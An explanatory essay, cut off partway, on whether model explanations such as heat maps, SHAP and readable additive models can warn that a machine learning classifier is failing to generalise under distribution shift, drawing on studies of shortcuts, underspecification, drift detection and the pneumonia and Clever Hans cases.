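# Using explanations to tell when a machine learning model is failing to generalise

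## What failing to generalise means, and why explanations were expected to show it

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Developers collect inputs labelled with the correct answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its predictions match those labels. The model generalises if it also predicts correctly on inputs outside that collection. Developers usually judge this by a test score, which can mislead them. Some researchers have therefore proposed also examining an explanation of how the model reaches its predictions to judge whether it will keep working.

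In an invented example, a farm advisory service trains a model to tell wheat leaves with rust, a fungal disease, from healthy ones. Its staff photographed the infected leaves on grey cloth in a laboratory and the healthy leaves in the field. They set aside a fifth of the photographs for testing, and the model labels 96% of these correctly. Farmers then use the model on photographs of leaves growing in their fields. An agronomist checks 200 of these photographs by hand and finds rust in 70. The model labelled 61 of those 70 as healthy because it had learned to recognise the grey cloth, which was not in the farmers' photographs.

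### Shifts and shortcuts

The *training distribution* is the population of inputs and labels from which the training data come. In the example, it is all the photographs that the staff might have taken in their two settings. *Held-out accuracy*, 96% in the example, is the share of correct predictions on data that the developers set aside from the same population. Inputs from the training distribution are *in-distribution*, and others, such as a rusty leaf against a field, are *out-of-distribution*. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on.

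If X is the input and Y is the label, the probability of meeting a given pair is P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X), or how common the input is times how likely the label is for that input. In a *covariate shift*, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, farmers in a dry region send pictures of paler leaves, but rust looks the same on them. In a *concept shift*, P(Y|X) itself changes. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) gives the example of a sudden change in the economy or in loan policy, after which the same application carries a different risk. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) sets out the standard taxonomy, which also includes changes in how common each label is, such as when a wet year brings more rust.

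A model that had learned the right rule would keep working under covariate shift, but not under concept shift, where the rule itself becomes wrong. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) calls concept shift the hardest kind of shift for any system that learns from examples, since no method can withstand arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

In practice, covariate shift and concept shift are harder to separate than the formulas suggest. No training photograph showed a rusty leaf in a field, so the training distribution does not define P(Y|X) for such pictures, and there is no old relation to compare with the new one. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the more general point that the usual measure of concept shift is ill-defined where new inputs do not overlap with old ones, and proposes a replacement that can be estimated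 from finite samples.

The cloth is a *shortcut*, also called a spurious signal: a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) use the word for the decision rule that relies on such a feature. They trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When they broke the link between position and shape, its accuracy fell to chance, because it had learned position rather than shape.

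At least three rules would have solved the original task: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on the held-out pictures, so high held-out accuracy is no evidence against a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a real case similar to the wheat leaves. A classifier detected pneumonia on X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because rates differed between hospitals.

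### Models that people can read, and explanations added afterwards

Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, call a model intelligible to the degree that a person can predict how a change to a feature will change the model's output, and can reliably modify that response. A stricter test would be whether the person can predict the output itself. Anyone who can do that can also predict the effect of a change, but the reverse does not hold. For example, nobody can add up a text classifier's thousands of word weights in their head, but a reader can tell from the sign and size of one weight what deleting that word would do.

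An *inherently intelligible model* is one whose own form a person can read. A short linear formula qualifies, and so does a generalised additive model,

y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

in which each f is a curve for one feature that a person can draw and inspect. Weld and Bansal's main illustration is a model of this type for the risk of dying from pneumonia, with a curve for asthma that ran against medical knowledge. Form alone guarantees little, though. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, observed that a person can work through a linear model with 20 parameters but hardly one with a thousand. Weld and Bansal also concede that readable models may predict less well than deep neural networks.

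A *post hoc explanation* describes a model's behaviour using a separate method applied after training. The method doesn't change the model, so it can be used with whichever model predicts best. A common form is the *feature attribution*, which scores each input feature for its contribution to one prediction. For an image, the scores form a heat map. One way to compute them is to measure how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another method, LIME, which hides random patches of the image and records the model's output each time. LIME then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, giving most weight to the altered images closest to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the patch scores. For the laboratory photographs of rusty leaves, an accurate heat map would highlight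 the cloth.

Concept scores test a model's response to ideas that people can name, such as grey cloth. An analyst collects some pictures that contain grey cloth and some that do not, then finds the direction that separates the two groups in the model's activations, which are the numbers a network computes between input and output. The score is how often a step in that direction would raise the model's output for "rust".

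Another approach, also based on activations, is to retrieve the training examples closest to the new input. For a farmer's rusty leaf, these would probably be healthy leaves in fields.

All of these simplify, and Weld and Bansal acknowledge that the explanation differs from how the model operates. Lipton worried that developers who tune explanations to satisfy users may end up with plausible but misleading ones.

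### The claim, and the reasoning behind it

Weld and Bansal give "distributional drift" as one of several reasons for wanting intelligible systems. A model may do poorly when the data it is used on differ from its training data, and the data may keep changing, as they do in spam detection and online advertising. Weld and Bansal write, "Intelligibility helps users determine when models are failing to generalize." They cite no study for this, describe no mechanism, and do not say which users or which explanations they mean.

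Ribeiro and colleagues had already made an argument that would support this expectation. People usually know something about the subject, so if they can see why a model made a prediction, they can use that knowledge to accept or reject it. Their example is a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism, with 94% held-out accuracy. LIME showed that it relied on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader can see without further data that a rule based on such words will not generalise to other texts about religion.

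The argument is persuasive because a person can supply information that is missing from the data. In the experiment with stars and moons, held-out pictures could not show whether the network used position or shape, but a person who saw that it used position could have predicted the failure immediately.

But the argument holds only if three things are true. The explanation has to match what the model does. The person has to recognise the feature as a shortcut, which is easy with a grey cloth but much harder with the fine, almost invisible image patterns that Geirhos and colleagues also count as shortcuts. And the model's reliance on that feature has to be what makes it fail after the coming shift.

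Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026) provide a small test of that last condition in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*. They modelled a survey of mental health among technology workers and generated artificial respondents. A classifier predicted whether each respondent had sought treatment, and SHAP, a widely used attribution tool, ranked the features. The researchers then weakened, one at a time and by up to half, the causal links through which the top five features affect treatment. Only weakening the top feature's link reduced precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) below 0.70, their criterion for failure.

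Lafrance and colleagues count this against SHAP, since four important features turned out to be safe. But the feature that broke had an average score six times that of the runner-up, which allows a more favourable reading. The more serious problem for a defender of explanations is that an expert looking for shortcuts would have had little reason to object to this feature. It recorded how far a respondent's condition interfered with work, which is a sensible predictor of seeking treatment.

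### What an explanation has to beat

Developers have other ways to learn that a model is failing, and most of them are cheaper than having people study explanations.

Fresh labels give the most direct evidence. Someone finds the correct answers for a sample of recent inputs and counts the errors, as the agronomist did. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) notes that labels are often unavailable once a model is in use, and slow and costly to obtain. Lafrance and colleagues simulated the delay with 300 cases a day for about 33 days, during which the link between interference with work and treatment weakened. An alarm on falling precision first went off after about ten days when labels arrived immediately, and roughly a week later when they arrived a week late. When labels were a month late, it never went off. This was almost inevitable,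 because only the labels from the first few days had arrived by the end of the simulation, and precision had not yet dropped on those days.

Most classifiers compute a probability for each possible label, and the highest of these serves as a confidence score that needs no extra computation. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) found in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* that confidence which matched accuracy on held-out data stopped matching it once the data shifted. Most of the methods they tried on a handwritten-digit classifier also gave confident predictions for images from an entirely different dataset. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, performed best on images under strong shift.

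In later work, a model's confidence in a single prediction has remained unreliable. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested scores of this type on 14 image models. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, the scores also accepted over 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Confidence may still be useful over a whole batch of predictions. *Suitability Filter* (2025) describes a family of methods that estimate accuracy on unlabelled data mainly from confidence.

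*Out-of-distribution detectors* flag inputs unlike the training data. Many of them reuse the model, measuring either its confidence or the distance between the new input's activations and those of the training data. Li and colleagues argue that neither measure shows whether an input is unlike the training data. A network can learn to separate cats from dogs without learning what separates both from an airplane, so it may confidently classify an airplane as a cat or a dog. In one test, they showed pictures of dogs to a network trained only on airplanes, cats and trucks. The distance score was higher for a dog than for an image from the training classes about 54% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Detection improved slowly with larger models and more training data, but errors remained.

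Such a detector might well miss the wheat model's failure. A rusty leaf in a field shares its background with every healthy leaf in the training data, and the model could be quite sure of its answer. A faithful heat map would at least show that the rust had played no part in that answer. Explanations have most to offer in cases like this. But a score alone can also make people wary, so an explanation has to do more than that to improve on a score. In an online study, *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021) found that participants trusted health predictions less when a score based on shift detection was low.

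*Tests for change in the inputs* compare a batch of new data with a batch of old. Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, studied them on images. Their procedure first reduces each image to a few numbers and then tests whether those numbers have changed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, for example, takes one number at a time and finds the largest gap between its old and new cumulative distributions,

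Z = max |F_old(z) − F_new(z)| over all values z.

When K numbers are tested at significance level α, a change is detected only if the smallest p-value is below α/K, which limits false alarms. Another test trains a second classifier on half of the data to tell old data from new. If it beats chance on the other half, the data have changed. The best dimensionality reduction in the experiments was the original classifier's output.

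Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that data shift constantly in practice, often harmlessly, and that nobody can measure how much a shift harms the model without labels. They suggest labelling the examples that the second classifier most confidently assigns to the new data, and checking the model on those. Their tests also apply to a batch as a whole, so they cannot show whether any single input is out-of-distribution.

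Concept shift can escape input tests entirely. In a simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, precision fell from 0.78 to below 0.70 while three types of input test gave no reliable alarm. One type raised occasional alarms, but it had already done so when the link between inputs and outcomes had barely weakened. The researchers designed the shift to leave the inputs unchanged, so it is unsurprising that the tests missed it. The result comes from one simulated dataset, but it indicates how much a model's performance can fall while its inputs still look ordinary.

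### Three tasks

Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish deciding whether to trust a model from deciding whether to trust one of its predictions. Monitoring a model in use is a third task, and success at any one of these is weak evidence of success at the others.

*Foreseeing failure before deployment* is the developer's task. The developer has the model and its training data, but often no data yet from the place where the model will be used. Most alternatives to explanations need new data, so they can't help at this stage. The strongest alternative is a deliberate test on data that differ from the training set, which Geirhos and colleagues want to make standard practice, or a simulated shift of the kind that Lafrance and colleagues built. A dozen photographs of rusty leaves outdoors would have revealed the wheat model's failure, but someone has to think of taking them. An explanation might reveal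 the cloth to a developer who had never thought of backgrounds.

*Noticing failure on a single input* is the problem the farmer faces when deciding whether to spray on the basis of one prediction about one photograph. Labels come too late and batch tests do not apply, so explanations are compared with confidence scores and out-of-distribution detectors. The danger is *overreliance*, which means following a model's prediction when it is wrong. A useful explanation has to reduce overreliance without making people reject correct predictions, even when the reader may have only a minute and no training in statistics.

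Whoever runs the service is responsible for *noticing failure across a stream of inputs*. Nobody can read thousands of heat maps a day, so software has to compare explanations in bulk and look for *explanation shift*, a change in the distribution of a model's feature attributions between training data and new data. The attributions are often Shapley values, which average a feature's effect on the prediction over all orders in which features can be added. Operators can also use input tests, accuracy estimates and labels that arrive late, so monitoring explanations is worthwhile only if it raises an alarm earlier than those methods or avoids raising one for harmless changes.

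## What theory says an explanation can reveal about unseen inputs

A warning of failure is most useful before the correct labels arrive. Until then, the only evidence is the model, its training data, perhaps a batch of new inputs, and what people know about the subject. Theorists have worked out some of what this evidence can and cannot reveal. Many of the limits apply to confidence scores and drift tests as much as to explanations. They are limits on what a computation can find, so a reader who knows the subject may still be able to add information.

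### Choosing between rules that fit

Suppose the wheat service collects new training photographs, half of them of rusty leaves. In both the laboratory and on farms, spots are visible on 90% of rusty leaves and absent from 90% of healthy ones, so the rule "spots mean rust" is right 90% of the time in both places. The staff lay 95% of the rusty leaves on grey cloth and photograph 95% of the healthy ones without it, so the rule "cloth means rust" is right 95% of the time in the training distribution. Farmers don't use cloth, so the cloth rule classifies all their leaves as healthy. If half of those leaves have rust, the rule is right 50% of the time.

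On 1,000 held-out photographs, the cloth rule gets about 950 right and the spots rule about 900. On 1,000 photographs from farms, the figures are 500 and 900. A developer who chooses by held-out accuracy will pick the cloth rule, which fails on farms, and a larger held-out set only makes that choice more certain.

A model that uses both features does no better. Code each feature as +1 if it points to rust and −1 if it points to health. If the two features err independently, the best formula for the training distribution is

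score = 2.9 × cloth + 2.2 × spots,

where the weights are the logarithms of the odds 95:5 and 90:10, and a positive score means rust. Cloth has the larger weight, so it decides every case in which the features disagree, and the predictions are exactly those of the cloth rule. The model's average confidence does fall on the farm photographs, from 95% to about 84%. That is some warning, but it badly understates a drop in accuracy to 50%.

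A reader can see from this formula that cloth outweighs spots, but not that cloth is the shortcut. If the first feature were a laboratory test for the fungus and the second were the cloth, the weights could be identical, and the model would keep working on farms because its prediction would follow the test whenever the two features disagreed. To tell these cases apart, a reader has to know something about rust and how the staff took the photographs.

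D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a case like this a structural failure. The shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, so every well-trained model will use it. The paper is mainly about *underspecification*, in which a training procedure can return many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. The wheat example would be underspecified if cloth matched the label in only 90% of the training photographs. Both rules would score 90%, and the model could learn either one, depending on details such as the random seed, the number that sets the network's starting weights and other chance elements of training.

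D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on the ordinary test set hardly varied, with a mean of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same images, the mean was 19.7% and the standard deviation 2.4 points. A model's ordinary test accuracy was a poor guide to its rank on the pixelated images. They also trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease. Two of these had nearly the same calibration (the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies) on the four camera types in the training data, but their calibration differed clearly on a fifth type.

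Seeds can also change how much a model relies on a particular shortcut. In the same study, 100 versions of a language model learned to score how similar two sentences are, and they performed about equally well on the test. The researchers measured whether each version rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. The correlation between these preferences and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across the versions. Small networks that learn to match brackets, which a later section covers, also differ in this way. An explanation therefore describes one trained model, and a developer who retrains the model needs a new explanation.

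Whether a reader can tell which of several equally accurate models will stay accurate on unseen inputs depends on the subject. A simple case in the 2020 study is a standard epidemic model with two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a patient is infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts can determine only that difference. The rate is 0.3 a day both when β = 0.5 and D = 5 and when β = 0.4 and D = 10. But the first pair implies that about 23% of the population will be infectious at the peak, and the second about 40%. An epidemiologist who knows that patients stay infectious for about five days can reject the second pair.

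Genetic risk scores are harder to judge by reading their formulas. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear formulas to predict pressure inside the eye from genetic variants. Many variants occur in clusters that nearly always appear together, and each formula used a different choice of representatives from these clusters. All the formulas did about equally well on British participants, but their performance varied far more on non-British participants, and the rank correlation between the two results was only 0.135. The formulas are all plain weighted sums, but reading them gives geneticists little reason to prefer one to another, because they often can't tell which variant in a cluster has a causal effect.

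### When the labels change and the inputs do not

Some failures leave no trace in anything that a computer can examine without labels. Let f be the model, D its training data, and x₁, …, xₙ a batch of new inputs. Every confidence score, drift test and feature attribution computes some quantity

T = T(f, D, x₁, …, xₙ),

possibly with the help of random numbers. The new labels do not appear in it.

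Suppose two worlds have the same P(X), but labels follow the old relation P(Y|X) in the first and a different one in the second. The model, its training data and the distribution of new inputs are the same in both worlds, so T has the same distribution too. An alarm based on T that goes off 5% of the time in the first world therefore goes off 5% of the time in the second. In a task with two labels, every label could be reversed in the second world. Accuracy would then fall from 95% to 5% without making the alarm any more likely.

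Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) proposed monitoring for explanation shift, but they write in *Explanation Shift* that their method does not overcome the known impossibility results on predicting a model's decline. In the simulation by Lafrance and colleagues, precision fell while the inputs stayed the same, so the unchanged model's attributions would have stayed the same too.

The proof doesn't cover a person who learns about the change from another source. Mougan and colleagues give shopping before, during and after the COVID-19 pandemic as an example of concept shift. Similarly, a café might use a model that predicts sandwich sales from the day of the week, explained by a curve that is high from Monday to Friday. If nearby offices close, the calendar doesn't change, so neither does the curve. But a manager who has seen the curve and hears about the closures knows that the weekday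 predictions are wrong. An explanation can therefore be useful without changing, provided that someone has read it and hears about the change in the world.

In practice, a change in the labels often comes with some change in the inputs, which a test may detect. But the size of that input change need not correspond to how much the model's performance drops.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

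Operators would most like to know the model's current accuracy, but *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) describes this as extremely hard and often impossible to estimate before labels arrive. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states exactly when it is possible. For an arbitrary classifier, the old labelled distribution and the new inputs determine the new accuracy if and only if they also determine the new P(Y|X). Since P(Y|X) could have changed in any way, this requires an assumption about the shift.

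Either of two common assumptions makes it possible to estimate accuracy on new inputs from old labelled examples. Under *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. If every kind of new input already occurs in the training distribution, one can weight each old example by p_new(x)/p_old(x) and compute the accuracy on the weighted examples. Under *label shift*, the labels become more or less common but the inputs for each label look the same as before, so P(X|Y) is constant. The weights are then p_new(y)/p_old(y). One can estimate both kinds of weight using the new inputs.

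It is hard to know which assumption holds. For example, a rule that predicts rust whenever a leaf has spots might be applied to 1,000 old labelled photographs. Of the 500 rusty leaves, 450 have spots, and of the 500 healthy ones, 150 do. The rule is right about the 450 rusty leaves with spots and the 350 healthy leaves without them, or 800 in total. In a new batch of 1,000 photographs, 780 leaves have spots.

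Under covariate shift, 75% of spotted leaves are still rusty (450 of 600) and 87.5% of unspotted leaves are still healthy (350 of 400), so the rule should be right on about 778 leaves. Under label shift, 90% of rusty leaves and 30% of healthy ones still have spots, so the batch must contain 800 rusty leaves to give 780 spotted ones (720 + 60). The rule should then be right on 860 leaves, made up of 720 rusty leaves with spots and 140 healthy leaves without. Accuracy has either fallen to 78% or risen to 86%, and the unlabelled photographs are equally consistent with both. Garg and colleagues give a more general example of this conflict and conclude that no method can be right for every kind of shift.

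An attribution cannot show which account is right either, because it comes from the same photographs and model. An agronomist who knows that the season was wet and that wet weather spreads rust has a reason to prefer the second account.

The original wheat failure violates even the covariate-shift condition, because the old data include no photographs of rusty leaves in a field to weight. The old field photographs all show healthy leaves, so an estimate based on them could indicate near-perfect performance even if the model missed most of the rust.

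A third assumption is that the model's confidence is well calibrated on the new data. Decker, Thon and colleagues (2024), in *Explanatory Model Monitoring to Understand the Effects of Feature Shifts on Performance*, note that confidence alone can predict accuracy if this holds. But Ovadia and colleagues found in 2019 that models tend not to stay well calibrated after a shift. In the example with cloth and spots, average confidence was 84% when accuracy was 50%.

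Garg and colleagues nevertheless estimated accuracy well from the model's confidence, using a simple correction. They choose a confidence threshold so that, on held-out data, the share of predictions above it equals the model's accuracy. The share of new predictions above that threshold is their estimate of accuracy on the new data. Across a range of image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods. They accept that their method, like every such method, must fail on some shifts. Explanations therefore have to improve on a method that takes little computation and does well on many ordinary shifts, and they are most likely to add something on the shifts that break its assumptions.

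### What an attribution score leaves open

The argument so far assumes that an explanation correctly shows which features a model uses. This assumption is easy to accept for a short formula, but *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that it can fail badly for feature attributions. The theorems cover SHAP, which computes Shapley values, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

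If a feature changes slightly from its current value, does the output change, and in which direction? This question is close to Weld and Bansal's definition of intelligibility. A user who wants to know whether a model depends on a watermark in an X-ray is asking a question of this kind.

SHAP and Integrated Gradients share two properties. They are *complete*, which means that the scores φⱼ of all the features add up to the gap between this output and the average output over a reference set, called the baseline:

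Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline.

They are also *linear*. If the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

The main theorem assumes that the feature can take a continuous range of values around its current one, and that the baseline includes some values outside the small neighbourhood the user is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size are rich enough to do this.

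Suppose that a user wants to tell two local behaviours apart, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays flat", and applies some decision rule to the scores. Let specificity be the rule's worst-case chance of recognising the first behaviour, and sensitivity its worst-case chance of recognising the second. Then for every complete and linear method and every decision rule,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

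Tossing a coin also gives a sum of 1, so the scores guarantee nothing better than guessing.

An example with a single feature shows why. The baseline values are 0 and 10, equally likely, and the input to be explained is 4. Completeness alone then requires the feature's score to be f(4) minus the average of f(0) and f(10). The four models below are linear between the values shown, except that model D is flat from 3 to 5.

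| Model | f(0) | f(4) | f(10) | Score at 4 | Effect of a small increase from 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | none |
| B | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | output rises |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | output falls |
| D | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | none |

The score can be zero whether the output near the input is flat, rising or falling, and model D gets a positive score for a feature whose small changes have no effect. This happens because the score depends on the outputs at 0 and 10, far from the input. Bilodeau and colleagues use the same approach in their general proof. For any local behaviour and any score, they construct a model that has both by adjusting it away from the input.

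Bilodeau and colleagues also give evidence that the problem extends beyond the worst case to simple functions and trained models. For functions of the form ax² − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve, they show that for suitable baselines the sign of the score disagrees with the direction of the output at least a quarter of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets, moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range, and compared the actual effect on the output with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that look only near the input, including gradients and LIME, did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was near chance on images.

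The image result is less damaging than it sounds because the researchers treated each pixel as a feature. Someone looking for a grey cloth in a heat map needs to see the right region and can tolerate errors in single pixels. The results on tabular data are harder to dismiss because their features are the ones a user would read.

Bilodeau and colleagues describe several ways around this problem. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores are informative. In the example above, a straight line's score at 4 is its slope times (4 − 5), so the user can work out the slope from the score. A plain gradient is reliable for small enough changes. And a user can always change the feature and run the model again. If the model's output changes no faster than its input, and the user wants to know whether changing one feature by up to 5% can change the output by at least 1%, the paper's formula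 implies that five random trials detect the dependence over 90% of the time, with no false alarms. For ten features changing together, the user would need roughly 20,000 trials, because the number grows exponentially with the number of features.

Under these theorems, attributions can still suggest which feature to test with a direct query. But the theorems imply that a suspected feature needs this test before anyone acts on it, and that a low attribution score does not rule a feature out.

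*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) shows that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because many equally good models exist. Suppose two equally accurate models rank a pair of overlapping features in opposite orders. A ranking that is faithful to each model will change if retraining produces the other model, while a ranking that never changes must be wrong about one of them. The only way to avoid both problems is to leave the pair unranked. For the genetic risk scores, that would mean reporting a cluster of variants as important without singling out any one of them.

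### Explanations of unfamiliar inputs

Using explanations to notice failures in a deployed model requires explaining inputs that may be unlike the training data, and the explanation method may itself work less well on them. Decker and colleagues warn that attributions can be sensitive to data shifts and small disturbances, so scores computed on drifted data may be unreliable. Two studies measured this directly and got different results.

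Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Explanations in Out-of-Domain Settings*, trained BERT, a 2018 language model, to judge the sentiment of reviews. They trained a classifier on each of six collections of reviews and tested it on that collection and two others. They used five attribution methods to pick out the most important words. They then measured how much the predicted probability fell when they masked those words, and how much of it remained when they kept only those words. A larger fall and more remaining probability both count as signs that the explanation is faithful to the model.

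Chrysostomou and Aletras expected the scores to drop on unfamiliar reviews, but in many cases they rose. For a classifier trained on Yelp reviews, one method's masking score rose from 0.16 on other Yelp reviews to 0.21 and 0.23 on two collections of film reviews. They call such increases misleading because randomly chosen words also scored higher on the film reviews, at 0.17 and 0.19, compared with 0.12 on Yelp. The method's lead over random choice was 0.04 in all three cases. The rise probably has more to do with how easily masking disturbs the model on unfamiliar text than with the explanations.

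Attention weights scaled by their gradients beat randomly chosen words in every test, on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Several other methods did no better than random on some unfamiliar collections, and one was worse than random even on familiar music reviews. The study therefore does not show that explanations generally get worse out of distribution. However, an operator tracking a raw faithfulness score could see it improve while the model got worse, since the Yelp classifier's F1 score, a measure of predictive performance, fell from 97 to between 87 and 89.

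The decline was clearer for images and tables. *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?* (Li, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) used photographs of wild animals from automatic cameras at four locations, and tested models on a location missing from their training data. A fidelity score for the heat maps fell from 0.778 on familiar locations to 0.584 on the unfamiliar one. With two training methods designed to help models generalise, the score fell less, but it started lower and ended at 0.597 and 0.520. On tabular data about urban land, a score for the scientific consistency of the attributions fell from 0.535 to −0.113.

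Some heat maps highlighted tree branches as well as the animal, even when the prediction was correct. Li, Qiao and colleagues count these explanations as unreliable. But if the model was using the branches, the heat map was accurate and gave a useful warning about a model that happened to be right. An explanation can look worse on new inputs because it no longer matches the model or because the model has started to rely on something odd. Only the first is a defect in the explanation, and a person looking at a single heat map usually can't tell which has happened.

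Li, Qiao and colleagues also trained models to keep their explanations consistent across locations. Accuracy at the unfamiliar location rose from 46.1% to 53.0%. This suggests that consistent explanations and good generalisation are connected, at least when training enforces the consistency. The result does not show whether an operator could use inconsistent explanations from an ordinary model to predict that the model is about to fail.

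## Faults that people found by looking at explanations

In several well-known cases, researchers read an explanation of an accurate model and found that the model relied on something it shouldn't have. The explanation served as a warning only if it exposed the fault before anyone saw the model fail. If the researchers turned to explanations because accuracy had already dropped on outside data, the explanation helped to account for the drop.

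### The pneumonia model

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was for hospitals to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. According to Caruana (2017), low-risk patients would get antibiotics and be told to call if they did not feel better.

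Neural networks made the most accurate predictions. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the features into a probability. The AUC is the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

Another method in the project produced rules that people could read. According to one of these rules, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the treatment worked very well. But a model that guided admissions could send these patients home without the treatment that had protected them.

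The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern, and they knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients. But they worried that the networks might have learned other harmful patterns that nobody could see. For example, if pregnant women had also received more intensive care, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

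Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets with a model that people could read in full. It extends the generalised additive model with terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ),

where p is the probability of death and each fⱼₖ is a coloured grid for two features together. The training procedure fits the one-feature curves first and then looks for pairs that explain the remaining errors. It kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs, which gave 56 terms for 46 features. On 4,352 held-out patients the AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of random forests, which combine many decision trees. Readability did not cost any accuracy here.

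The asthma term was negative. With an invented value of −0.3, for example, asthma would multiply the predicted odds of death by 0.74, lowering an otherwise average patient's predicted risk from 10.9% to 8.3%.

An expert can repair the model by deleting the asthma term or by redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. Weld and Bansal instead suggest adding a feature that records whether a lung specialist has seen the patient recently, then retraining the model. They expect that asthma by itself would then raise the predicted risk, but they did not test this. The case for redrawing the term rests on medical knowledge, because held-out accuracy can't show whether the new term is right. The held-out asthma patients received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so the correction would probably make the predictions for them worse.

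This is the clearest example of an explanation giving a warning that other methods could not have given in time. Using the model would have changed the asthma patients' treatment and therefore their outcomes. This concept shift would not have changed the inputs, so a test for input changes could not have detected it, and the first new labels to reveal it would have been deaths.

However, the failure remains a prediction, since the team never used the networks on patients. The researchers already knew about the asthma pattern from the earlier rules, so the 2015 model did not discover it. The model did reveal that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but left this for further investigation.

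Such readings can be uncertain. For example, the same model's curve for age drops above 100. Weld and Bansal suggest that doctors may treat patients more aggressively past that age. Caruana and colleagues think the drop is probably not real, because the data include very few patients over 95. The two explanations have different consequences for a hospital, but the curve alone doesn't show which is right.

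Reading every term also becomes impractical as models grow. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained a model of this type to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. It had over 4,000 terms, so they examined only the six largest contributions to risk for each of three patients. They could easily have missed a harmful pattern elsewhere in the model.

### The horse classifier and the copyright tag

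Interpreting a whole image classifier is even harder, because its input pixels have no fixed meaning. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) used heat maps instead in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions.

The researchers studied two classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model that summarises small patches of an image and applies a linear formula to the summary. Their average precision on horses, which measures how well a model ranks photographs with horses above those without, was almost the same, at 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier and 81.6% for the neural network.

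The heat maps came from *layer-wise relevance propagation*, which starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. If zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to unit j in the next layer, then unit i receives the score

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

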